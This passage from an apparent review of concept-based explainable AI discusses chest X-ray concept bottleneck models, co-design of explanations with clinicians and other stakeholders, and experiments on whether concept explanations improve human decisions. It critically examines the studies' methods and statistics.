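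For 3,590 X-rays, the researchers also compared the concepts in each explanation with those in the original report. In the table below, precision is the share of the explanation's concepts that also appear in the report, recall is the share of the report's concepts that also appear in the explanation, and F1 combines the two.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.823 |
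| XCBs | 0.598 | 0.854 | 0.703 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.527 |

The paper's text gives higher F1 scores for the same test (0.842, 0.799 and 0.658) than the table, but the table's scores match those calculated from the precision and recall. The ranking is the same for both sets of scores.

The test method favours XpertXAI. The researchers used the radiologist's list of phrases, which only XpertXAI had learned to predict, to identify the concepts in each report. They also took five concepts from XCBs and only two from XpertXAI, which gave XCBs more chances to include a wrong one. In the test with 60 X-rays, the radiologist could easily tell a heatmap from a list of words, so the low scores for heatmaps may reflect the format more than who chose the concepts. Only the comparison with XCBs can help show whether that choice matters, but XCBs also differ from XpertXAI in design.

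For diagnosis, XpertXAI had an F1 of 0.861, against 0.792 for XCBs and 0.631 for the ordinary classifier. But when the researchers replaced the decision tree with a small neural network, the radiologist's concepts gave only 0.678, worse than XCBs. The advantage therefore depends partly on the choice of classifier.

The radiologist's list also has a weakness in that some of its concepts just restate the answer. The only concept for cardiomegaly, which means an enlarged heart, is "enlarged heart", and the only concept for a healthy X-ray is "unremarkable". These concepts give a doctor nothing further to check, and they make the perfect scores on healthy X-rays less impressive than they seem. An expert who is asked which phrases indicate a disease will naturally include some that just mean the disease. Developers need to tell the expert what the concepts are for, which is a reason to work together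 on the list instead of requesting one.

### A radiologist's map of findings and diseases

For a later system, XpertCausal, the same researchers also asked a radiologist how each concept relates to each disease. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) describes how the radiologist refined the earlier list to 11 concepts and marked each one's link with each of six labels as strong, weak or absent. "Enlarged heart" has a strong link with cardiac failure, which replaced cardiomegaly as a label, and no other links. "Opacities" has weak links with suspected cancer, pneumonia and cardiac failure.

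Most bottleneck models go from concepts to diseases. XpertCausal starts with the probability that a disease produces a finding, and treats each disease as a separate chance for the finding to appear:

P(concept k is present | diseases) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × ∏ⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ).

The product covers the diseases the patient has. The number ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link between disease *j* and concept *k*, and λₖ is the probability that the concept appears without any of the diseases. This is called a noisy-OR model.

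For example, suppose the link between cardiac failure and an enlarged heart has a strength of 0.7, and 5% of patients without cardiac failure have an enlarged heart anyway. A patient with cardiac failure then has an enlarged heart with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.715. If 10% of patients have cardiac failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability of cardiac failure once the model detects an enlarged heart:

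(0.1 × 0.715) / (0.1 × 0.715 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.61.

The real system does this for all the concepts and every combination of diseases. Training adjusts the strengths of the links, but any link the radiologist marked as absent stays at zero. The explanation lists the concepts that contributed most to the predicted diseases. This is more faithful than XpertXAI's explanation, which lists the concepts with the highest scores whether or not the decision tree used them.

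The researchers compared XpertCausal with XpertXAI, an ordinary classifier, and a version of XpertCausal that learned all its links from the data. In the results below, AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with a disease above those without it, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
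|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Same model with learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The first two rows are the most informative, because those models used the same concept detector and the same method of inference. The radiologist's links made the predictions more accurate and prevented some strange results. The version with learned links had a fairly strong link (0.463) between pneumothorax and "unremarkable", as if air around the lung made an X-ray look normal.

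This is good evidence that a radiologist's knowledge can improve a model, but it concerns the choice of links. Every concept model in the comparison used concepts that a radiologist had chosen, so we can't tell from the results what that choice contributed. Rafferty and colleagues also count the agreement between XpertCausal's links and the radiologist's as a strength, but that agreement is partly built into the design. They leave radiologists' evaluation of the explanations to future work.

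### Disagreement between experts

Experts may disagree about what a concept means or whether a particular case shows it. Both systems relied on one radiologist's choices. Rafferty and colleagues reply that the concepts are standard findings and that radiologists normally report on their own. Other radiologists would therefore probably recognise the terms, but they may still apply them differently. The labels came from existing reports, presumably by many radiologists, so the model learned from any inconsistencies between them. The concept detector in the 2026 study had its lowest AUROC, 0.725, on consolidation, compared with 0.907 on "unremarkable". The researchers point out that consolidation is rarer in the data, but disagreement between the report writers might also have contributed.

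Doctors would still interpret "consolidation" in their own ways when they read the explanation, even if experts had no part in the design. Developers can find which terms need a stricter definition by having several experts label the same cases separately. For example, radiologists usually call a rounded spot in the lung a nodule if it is up to 3 centimetres across and a mass if it is larger, so measuring the spot would settle many disputes over which term applies.

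The objection does count against relying on one expert, particularly one who isn't a typical user. A consultant radiologist may find "irregular hilum" easy to check, while a junior doctor in an emergency department may not.

### Plausible lists

People tend to choose concepts that make sense to them. Explanations built from those concepts may be plausible without being faithful to how the model works, and so may make its wrong advice more convincing.

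Some researchers deliberately prioritise plausibility. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. They argue that users need an answer to "Why does this make sense?" more than to "How did the algorithm decide?". If a system recommends a different dose of a drug, for instance, numerical scores for age, blood pressure and kidney function don't tell a nurse why the change is clinically reasonable. They propose using generative AI to write explanations that do, and putting plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm where appropriate. They recognise that designers must also find ways to keep these explanations faithful. This is essential if the explanations are meant to expose errors, because a language model can write a sensible-sounding reason for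 a wrong dose as easily as for a right one.

Users can choose the terms of an explanation without changing what it reveals about the model. The Colorado developers did not change what the explanation reported when they replaced "child has siblings: False" with "child does not have siblings", or when they added up the contributions of the age features. But if they had hidden the missing birth dates because screeners found them odd, the explanation would have been more plausible and less faithful. A better response to such an objection is to find out why the model uses the feature and, if there is no good reason, to retrain the model without it.

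Having decision-makers help choose the concepts doesn't guarantee faithfulness in a bottleneck model. A concept score can carry hidden information no matter who chose the concept, so developers still have to test for this leakage.

### Accuracy and unfamiliar concepts

Restricting a model to concepts that people understand can make it less accurate, as it did for the bird photographs in Koh and colleagues' study. Neither chest X-ray study found this loss of accuracy, since both XpertXAI and XpertCausal did better than the ordinary classifier. But the concept models had also learned from findings in the radiology reports, while the ordinary classifier learned only from the diagnoses. A classifier that learned from both without a bottleneck might have matched them.

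A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if the explanation helps people catch more errors. Suppose an ordinary model is right 90% of the time, and doctors accept 95% of its right advice and correct 30% of its wrong advice. The team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, or 88.5%. Now suppose a concept model is right only 87% of the time, but its explanations help doctors correct 60% of its wrong advice, and they still accept 95% of its right advice. The team reaches 0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.6 = 0.9045, or about 90.5%. If the explanations made no difference to the doctors, the team would reach only 86.6%, so developers would have to measure how much the explanations help doctors catch errors.

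A related worry is that the most accurate models use concepts that no expert has, which an expert's list would leave out. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for directions that represent concepts, similar to concept activation vectors. They kept concepts that a second network could learn from example positions and that were less typical of human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and did better on new positions.

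So an expert's vocabulary can be incomplete, but experts can extend it. The grandmasters learned from examples, without first needing a name for each concept. However, a before-and-after comparison of four players is weak evidence, because they might have improved partly through practice. Strange ideas are also easier to accept in chess, where a player can test a move by working out the replies, than in medicine, where a doctor who sees an unfamiliar pattern on an X-ray has no such quick test.

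Developers elsewhere could still do something similar by searching a trained model for recurring patterns, showing examples to the people who will use its advice, and adding a pattern to the list of concepts if those people learn to recognise it. Users would still help choose the concepts but would not be limited to the ones they already had.

### Lists proposed by language models

A language model can write a list of concepts in seconds, but the radiologist needed only about 20 minutes for XpertXAI's list. Labelling the images usually takes far more work, and Rafferty and colleagues avoided most of it because every X-ray already had a written report. Developers in a field without such reports would need another source of labels, whether an expert or a language model wrote the list.

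The quality of the list of concepts matters more than the time it takes to write. Language models often propose concepts that an image can't show. Better models and more precise instructions should reduce such mistakes. Developers can also tell a language model who the readers are and what they can see, but only if the developers already know this. The Colorado developers learned from the screeners that staff were discouraged from comparing a case with similar past ones.

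It would probably make sense to have a language model draft the list, then let users remove concepts they can't check and add missing ones. Explanations from XCBs often scored well on cancer cases, which suggests that a list made without expert input can be a reasonable start. None of these studies tested a list that experts had edited in this way.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare the decisions people make using stakeholder-chosen concepts with those they make using developer-chosen ones. The chest X-ray studies measured how well the explanations matched reports or a radiologist's opinion, and the Colorado study measured what screeners found helpful.

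The closest result concerns parts of images, which need not correspond to named concepts. Zytek and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which some participants marked the parts of a picture they thought mattered most for identifying the object in it. Participants then tried to classify pictures using either those parts or the parts SHAP had selected as important to a model. The parts people had chosen were not necessarily more helpful. Recognising an everyday object is very different from checking a medical finding, but the result is a reason not to assume that people's choices will be better.

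A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same cases and the same advice. One group would see explanations based on a list of concepts that doctors had helped to choose, and the other would see explanations based on a list that developers had written alone. The advice would need to be wrong often enough for the experimenters to compare how many errors each group caught. They would also compare how much correct advice each group rejected. The system would need to detect the concepts on both lists equally accurately. Otherwise, one group might do better only because its explanations contained fewer mistakes.

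## How stakeholders and developers design explanations together

A single radiologist chose the concepts for XpertXAI, whereas co-design gives more people a say in more of the decisions. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), an account of work on a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes, defines co-design as "collective creativity" that involves end users and other stakeholders throughout the design process. Participatory design is an older name for much the same approach, and designers use both terms loosely. In *Participatory design*, Wacnik, Daly and Verma (2024) reviewed 88 articles and found that stakeholders took part in several stages of the work in 65 of them.

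Researchers can also interview people about their work to get useful ideas for explanations, then decide the requirements themselves. For example, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held two group interviews with seven nurses and resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. The clinicians said they judge patients partly by looking at them from the end of the bed, and that much of what they see is missing from the records. They also suggested sorting the reasons for a recommendation by organ system.

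In a usability test, people try something that designers have already made, as the Colorado screeners did when they rated displays for child-welfare cases. In an expert consensus study, specialists rate general statements, often without any particular system in mind. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that full participation, unlike consultation, continues over time and shares power. It also reports criticism of projects that claim to use co-design but hold only one workshop where people comment on the designers' ideas. Several of the projects below are borderline cases.

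### Disclosure lists and concept vocabularies

Co-design can produce a list of what people want to know about a system, such as how confident it is or what data it learned from. It can also produce a concept vocabulary, which sets out the properties of a case that the model must detect and use, such as consolidation on an X-ray. Developers can often satisfy a disclosure list by adding information to the screen, but to adopt a concept vocabulary they usually have to label data and train the model differently.

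Most published co-design projects produce screen designs or lists of information to disclose. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of medical projects, cites 21 studies in which participants helped develop displays and explanations, and six in which clinicians helped identify variables for training a model. Those six are only partly relevant, because a variable is not necessarily a concept that a reader can check.

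In a review of 69 studies of explainable AI for cancer, cited in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, 73% of the studies left clinicians out of system design. For *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected the reasons designers gave for their choices in 43 papers on clinical interfaces. Some reasons rested mainly on the designers' own views, so Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 health professionals to check them.

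### The Geneva workshops

In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) describe six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. They selected 31 of 44 applicants: 11 health professionals, six administrative and communication staff, four software developers, three medical students, a researcher, and six representatives of patients, carers and parents. Between 20 and 29 people attended each session.

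The first workshop began with seven open questions, which participants answered on sticky notes before anyone introduced a framework or explained the technology. The researchers sorted the 275 statements into 74 categories. Participants often wanted to know where the AI's information came from, whether anyone had used AI at all, what data it used and whether a person would review the result.

For the second workshop, the researchers took 26 possible indicators of transparency from the EU AI Act, a Swiss e-government standard and an index developed at Stanford. They kept 18, and each participant sorted these into "essential", "useful but not essential" and "accessory". The ability to request human review of an automated decision came top, with 84% calling it essential and nobody calling it accessory. Explaining the factors behind an output, documenting the training data and stating the model's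 confidence each got 68%. The two indicators of environmental impact got 4%.

In the third workshop, participants considered five uses of AI: a public chatbot, a tool that summarises documents for clinicians, triage, diagnosis and treatment recommendations. They rated the risk of each use from 1 to 5 and, for each transparency indicator, gave the minimum score from 1 to 10 that they would need to accept that use. They repeated the ratings in the fourth workshop, after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits.

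After the briefing, the average minimum was 6.5 for the chatbot and 7.7 for diagnosis and treatment. Human review no longer ranked first, averaging 8.2, slightly below stating confidence (8.7) and explaining the factors (8.6). The ranking therefore depends on how the researchers asked the question. The differences are also small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which was typically two to four points.

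The briefing made little difference; the average for each use of AI rose by no more than 0.25 points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues infer that teaching people about AI is no substitute for building transparency into the system. They may be right, but one short briefing without a comparison group is weak evidence, and they acknowledge that longer training might have had more effect.

In the fifth workshop, lawyers answered participants' questions about liability, consent and the limits of legally required explanations. The researchers used the answers to draft practical solutions for the sixth workshop. There, eight small groups rated each solution as unacceptable, in need of rework or satisfactory. Of 151 solutions, the groups accepted 79, marked 44 for further discussion, sent 26 back for rework and rejected two, one of which was to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan.

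The researchers added data confidentiality and patient consent to the original 18 indicators, making 20, because participants had raised both matters throughout. This is a good argument for starting with open questions. The researchers still controlled much of the content, since they took the other indicators from existing frameworks and participants proposed only four of the 151 solutions.

The Geneva list sets out what developers should disclose. The item "Explain determining factors" calls for the developer of a pneumonia model to give reasons, but doesn't specify whether the reasons should mention consolidation, the patient's temperature or an area of the image.

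### Cards, a review screen and a Delphi study

In *The AI-DEC*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024) asked workers to assemble explanations from a deck of cards. The cards cover an explanation's content (such as an example or a counterfactual), its form (such as a list or a diagram), when it appears, and whether the user can reply to it. Blank cards let people add their own ideas. The sixteen participants all used AI in their jobs; six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each spent about an hour with a researcher.

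Stakeholders' designs depended on the AI's role in their work. Doctors, who made the final decisions themselves, wanted to check the AI's output and correct its errors. Bank staff used a system that approved or rejected loans, so they wanted help explaining its decisions and advising customers what to do next. In management, where software set people's shifts and tasks, workers wanted to be able to step in when something unusual happened. One radiologist designed a short list of alternative diagnoses for experts and a fuller explanation with causes and examples for trainees.

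A loan officer wanted to change a customer's details and see how the result would change. The Colorado screeners had rarely found this kind of display helpful, probably because they can't change a family's history, whereas a loan officer can advise a customer to borrow less. The loan officer also asked for the debt-to-income ratio, which bank staff use every day. This request comes close to a concept vocabulary, but most of the cards deal with the type and format of an explanation.

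*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a review screen for a Google system that interviews patients by text message. The system must not give patients a diagnosis or treatment plan itself. It drafts a case note and a message to the patient, and a doctor edits them and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up.

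Ten outpatient doctors helped design the screen, each in a one-hour video call. After an interview, each doctor spent 20 minutes drawing the screen they wanted and then explained it. All of them wanted a SOAP note, a standard format with subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections that they knew from their training. They also asked to see the full conversation and to be able to edit the note. The final screen had all three features. The full conversation is particularly useful for finding errors because a doctor can check whether the patient reported a symptom that appears in the note.

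The researchers later interviewed seven doctors who had used the screen in simulated consultations. They liked the format but found editing mentally demanding and complained that the subjective section was often one long paragraph. They also wanted more choices than sending the message or arranging a follow-up. The original ten had asked for editing, but nobody could judge how much work it would be until doctors tried the screen on cases.

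Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, studied explanations in general, without designing a system. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements over several rounds and the researchers revise the list between rounds. They started with 21 attributes of a good explanation from published research and invited 135 people to rate them. Thirty-nine took part, including clinicians, AI developers and researchers who study explanation.

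By the second round there were 18 attributes. At least 80% of participants rated nine of them important, and the researchers classed these as critical:

| Attribute | Rated important |
|---|---|
| Suited to its purpose | 97% |
| Comprehensible | 94% |
| Informative | 94% |
| Suited to the user | 91% |
| Suited to the field and its terms | 91% |
| States uncertainty | 91% |
| Relevant to the decision | 88% |
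| Faithful to the model | 84% |
| Objective | 81% |

The researchers classed the other nine attributes, such as being interactive (75%) or counterfactual (66%), as desirable but not essential. The critical attributes are sensible but too general to determine a design. For example, 91% thought an explanation should suit its field and use the field's terms, but the researchers did not ask which terms.

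### Steps for building a concept vocabulary

None of these four projects produced a concept vocabulary. Developers who want one could take the following steps:

1. Choose participants who do the same job, with the same experience, as the people who will read the explanations.
2. Collect the terms they use when they discuss real cases.
3. Write a definition for each term.
4. Have several people label the same cases separately, and measure how often they agree.
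5. Test whether a model can learn to detect each concept.
6. Test the explanations with users.
7. Revise the list.

Most of these steps have published examples, but no single project seems to have published all of them. Geneva's mixed panel is an example of careful recruitment, although it worked on a disclosure list.

XpertXAI's radiologist marked phrases in X-ray reports to collect terms from real cases. Developers can also start from a list that experts already use. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) mentions earlier work in which researchers asked dermatologists, radiologists and birdwatchers for the guidelines they follow. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) takes its concepts from a clinical scale for pain in sheep, which includes signs such as a flat or rotated ear. Its dataset labels each sign separately,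 so the model can learn the signs individually.

Software can also propose the concepts. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024) developed a method that finds several sets of concepts that predict the answer. An expert is then meant to choose the set that best fits their expectations. On health records, the method found four of five concepts that the researchers had defined in advance. Choosing by expectations may favour plausible concepts over ones that readers can check.

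The method in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) prompts a language model to propose concepts as yes-or-no questions about a patient's notes, and to avoid vague or overlapping ones. "Does the note mention this patient experiencing difficulty?" is too vague, because the difficulty might be financial or physical. A question about homelessness overlaps too much with an existing one about housing insecurity, because the two would nearly always have the same answer. These rules are also useful for defining terms that people propose. On a standard chest X-ray, for instance, developers could define an enlarged heart as one that is more than half as wide as the chest.

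The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two people give the same label, but this can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors look for consolidation on 100 X-rays. Both see it on 20, neither sees it on 60, and each sees it alone on 10. They agree on 80%. Each doctor says yes 30% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

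Now suppose that, for a rarer sign, both doctors say yes on two X-rays and no on 88, and each says yes on five where the other says no. They agree on 90%, but kappa is only about 0.23. The doctors rarely agree about which patients have the sign, so the term needs a better definition or should come off the list. The developers of the two chest X-ray systems took their labels from existing reports, so they skipped this step.

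They tested how well their later model detected each concept, but developers also need to know whether the list includes enough concepts to explain the model's predictions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* proposes erasing every listed concept from the model's internal representation of each image and counting how many predictions change. If too few change, the model can reach its answers without the listed concepts, so the list is too limited to explain them.

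Researchers have tested concept models with users, as Bogani and colleagues did with fraudulent emails, but published revisions of concept lists are harder to find. A radiologist shortened XpertXAI's list for the later system without evidence from a test of doctors' decisions. A revision based on such a test would show which concepts help readers catch errors.

### Limits of participation

Participants are seldom typical users. Those in Geneva were volunteers, and all 29 who answered the opening survey had already used AI in their own lives. Kyrimi and colleagues did not include patients, and none of the 17 regulators they invited replied. Busy people are also hard to recruit. Clark and colleagues could not interview any consultants because of staffing problems, and their sessions lasted only about 35 minutes. The Geneva researchers kept each workshop short enough to fit into a lunch break.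 If only enthusiasts have time to take part, the vocabulary may not suit the tired or sceptical doctors who have to use it.

People also struggle to say what they need from a system they have never used. Thirteen of the 29 respondents in Geneva had not heard of AI transparency before. Several workers in the card study thought designing explanations for an unfamiliar system would be hard, and some suggested giving participants a short summary of what the system can and cannot do. Working through real cases should also help, though experts will still use some patterns they can't put into words.

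Participants may have little power over the final choice. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) notes that stakeholders often join for only one phase, while experts keep control of defining the problem, deploying the system and governing it afterwards. The doctors who helped design Google's review screen worked from a prompt that had already settled that the AI would talk to patients and then ask a doctor for approval, so they could change only the screen. Participants had more influence in Wikinsert, a project described in *Participatory AI* (2025). Discussions with them led to an explicit rejection of automation, so the developers avoided building features that nobody wanted.

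The people who make decisions may also disagree with those affected by them. For example, a doctor may want to use "non-compliant" as a concept for a patient who missed two appointments, while the patient objects that there was no bus to take. "Missed two appointments" would be a better concept, because both can check it and it doesn't assign blame. Other conflicts have no such compromise, such as when a patient wants the care plan to record that AI was involved and the doctor doesn't. In Geneva, the groups that rejected this proposal included both staff and patients, and each group gave one agreed rating, so the totals can't show whether staff and patients disagreed. Developers could have them vote separately, but would still have to decide whose view should prevail.

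People may prefer an explanation that does not improve their decisions. In the Delphi study, participants preferred the fuller of two explanations by 88% to 12% in one medical case and by 72% to 28% in another, but the study did not test whether it would help a doctor notice wrong advice. *Participatory AI* describes a project that adapted a model's probabilities to farmers' expectations, and notes that doing so can conflict with staying faithful to the model. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns that a persuasive explanation of incorrect advice can create unwarranted trust. Developers therefore need to test explanations on cases where the AI is wrong. If doctors prefer the longer explanation but catch more errors with the shorter one, the shorter one is the better design, provided they will still read it.

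## Whether concept explanations improve decisions

Few experiments have measured whether concept explanations improve people's decisions. The largest is by Bogani and colleagues, whose email model used "time pressure" as a concept. Their 705 participants made 6,959 decisions, and the design separates the effect of AI advice from the effects of seeing the concepts and of being able to correct them.

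### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the same experiment with two tasks. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether birds were Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each participant judged ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The AI was wrong on two of the ten.

Both models were concept bottleneck models with six concepts, three pointing to each answer. The bird concepts included a white throat and a striped chest. Participants worked in one of four conditions:

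- no AI support;
- the AI's answer alone (label only);
- the answer and the six concepts, each marked as detected or not detected;
- the same display, but with concepts that participants could switch on or off to see whether the AI's answer changed.

| Condition | Emails | Birds | Birds the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% |
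| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of AI support than without it. On the birds, only the two groups with concepts beat the unaided group by a statistically significant margin, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. But the full groups with concepts did not differ significantly from the label-only group in either task, so these results don't show that concepts help more than a label alone.

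### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

On the emails that the AI got wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Because the AI got only a fifth of the emails wrong, this 13-point gain adds less than three points to overall accuracy. The concepts don't seem to have reduced accuracy on the other emails, since the overall figures imply that both groups were right on about 87% of them. In the team accuracy formula, *q* rose and *p* stayed about the same, which is what a good explanation should achieve.

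People with no AI support did about as well on these emails as people who saw the concepts. Most likely, showing only the AI's label led some participants to repeat its mistakes, and showing the concepts prevented this.

The evidence is thin, though. The p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and each participant saw only two of these emails, from a pool of six. Participants with editable concepts saw everything the others saw, yet they did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

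Bogani and colleagues did not find the same result in the bird task, where there were no significant differences between the groups on the birds that the AI got wrong. Participants with editable concepts were right on 60% of these birds. Estimates from the overall figures are about 69% for people without AI, 55% for the label-only group and 50% for those with concepts they could not edit, though rounding could shift each estimate by four or five points. If concepts helped at all with the birds, they mostly helped people accept the AI's right answers, and even that difference, 90% with concepts against 85% with the label alone, could easily be due to chance.

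The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird task, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 had no AI support, 38 saw only the label and nine had editable concepts. The people who remained in the first two groups were therefore probably more attentive than average, which would make the concepts look less helpful than they were.

### Whether people make good corrections

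Koh and colleagues tested only perfect corrections. Real users are less thorough, but they change wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the email task, participants changed 22% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. In the bird task, they changed 33% and 5%. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

Participants were about as accurate on the emails where they changed a concept (82%) as on the others (83%). On the birds, they were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. Without the 30 of 86 participants who never edited a bird concept, accuracy in the editable condition rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%, but only just (p = 0.049).

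Self-selection could explain part of the result. People who edit are probably more careful, and the researchers excluded non-editors from one group but not from the comparison group. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding non-editors did not produce a comparable improvement in the email task, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result.

This is a reasonable reply, but their own supplementary figures weaken it. These figures compare the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) with the odds for people who had no AI. Leaving out the non-editors raised this odds ratio from 1.65 to 2.04 (about 24%) in the email task and from 1.98 to 2.69 (about 36%) in the bird task. Yet editing could hardly have improved the email model's answers. Setting every concept to its true value raised that model's accuracy on its test emails only from 92.3% to 93%, while it raised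 the bird model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. Much of the increase in the email task therefore probably reflects who chose to edit, as may part of the increase in the bird task.

A fairer comparison includes the people who never edited. The whole group with editable bird concepts scored four points higher than the label-only group. If the non-editors gained nothing from the extra display, the 65% who did edit gained an average of 4/0.65, or about six points. That is close to the seven-point gap in the published comparison, but chance could easily have produced the four-point difference, so the six-point estimate is just as uncertain.

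An earlier experiment also found little benefit from editing. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play 15 games of Blackjack. After a first game without AI, a model suggested each move. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total in the player's hand. Eight groups of 13 people each had a different combination of model and display. The two models were right 98.9% and 81.3% of the time in testing. The four displays were the suggestion alone, the suggestion with concepts, concepts that players could edit, and editable concepts with heatmaps.

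With the better model, players who saw concepts they could not edit chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement across both models was significant (p = 0.042), but the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts a change in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have roughly doubled the p-value, putting it above the usual 0.05 threshold. Players who edited concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

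No group played without AI throughout. The first games give a rough baseline of 74.4%, but players were new to the task then, so practice may explain some of the later improvement.

Furby and colleagues also found that players' edits to the worse Blackjack model made its concepts more accurate and kept its suggestions as good as before or improved them. The better model's suggestions tended to get worse after edits. The researchers conclude that people and models give weight to different concepts. Another explanation is that many edits were not meant as corrections. The researchers classed 160 of the 243 edits as adjustments, which included cases where players tried several values to see what would happen. Bogani and colleagues point out that players also had to use a sliding scale for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

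Editing concepts may work better when users know more about them than the model does. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender whose accuracy improved by 20% to 47% when users edited its concepts. People can usually judge what they want to read, but a novice can easily make a wrong correction to a concept such as a sparrow's eyebrow.

### When concepts might help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are more likely to help when users find the task hard, the concepts are easy to identify, and users actively work with them. They base the first two conditions on differences between the email and bird tasks. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their answers about emails but only 12% of those about birds, although people without AI were about equally accurate on both. Someone who already feels sure has little reason to read an explanation. The bird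 concepts were also easier to identify. When two of the researchers labelled the items separately, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels and 74% of the email labels. The researchers base the third condition, active use, on the people who edited the bird concepts.

These conditions are plausible, but two tasks are not enough to establish them. The bird task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. The only significant improvement when the advice was wrong goes against two of the three conditions, because it came in the email task, where people felt more confident and the concepts were vaguer.

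The researchers also made the tasks easier to do with concepts than real work would be. A fraud investigator would have the sender's address, but the researchers removed it from the emails because a suspicious address reveals many frauds and was not among the six concepts. They also chose bird photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird, whereas a birdwatcher might see only its back.

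Wrongly detected concepts may also lead people to reject good advice. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the AI identified correctly, each wrong concept seemed to make people who could not edit the concepts less likely to accept the right answer. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the decline in the first group was not significant on its own. If the effect is real, letting people correct wrong concepts may prevent it.

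Seeing or editing concepts did not significantly change participants' overall trust in the AI in either task. Those who edited concepts rated it lower than the label-only group did on one question, whether it could do better than a novice. This may be because they had spent more time looking at its mistakes.

### Explanations that use dermatologists' criteria

Most of these participants were amateurs, but the dermatology experiments tested specialists, with explanations in terms they already used. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. It learned from images on which dermatologists had marked the established signs, and it gave those signs as its reasons. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial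 intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians tested it. They trusted the AI more and felt more confident in their diagnoses when it gave reasons than when it gave none. Their accuracy was also slightly higher, but not significantly.

The same group found a significant improvement in a second experiment (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). According to its 2024 preprint, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images in the same order, this time also with the AI's most confident reason in words and an outline of the area where it applied. One reason was "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin", which are projections around the edge of a mole.

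Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles counted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Experience made no clear difference to how much they gained.

The researchers suggest several reasons why this experiment found an improvement when the earlier one had not. The AI was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, and the screen left out concepts in which the AI had lower confidence. If the last difference contributed, developers should show only the most reliable concepts.

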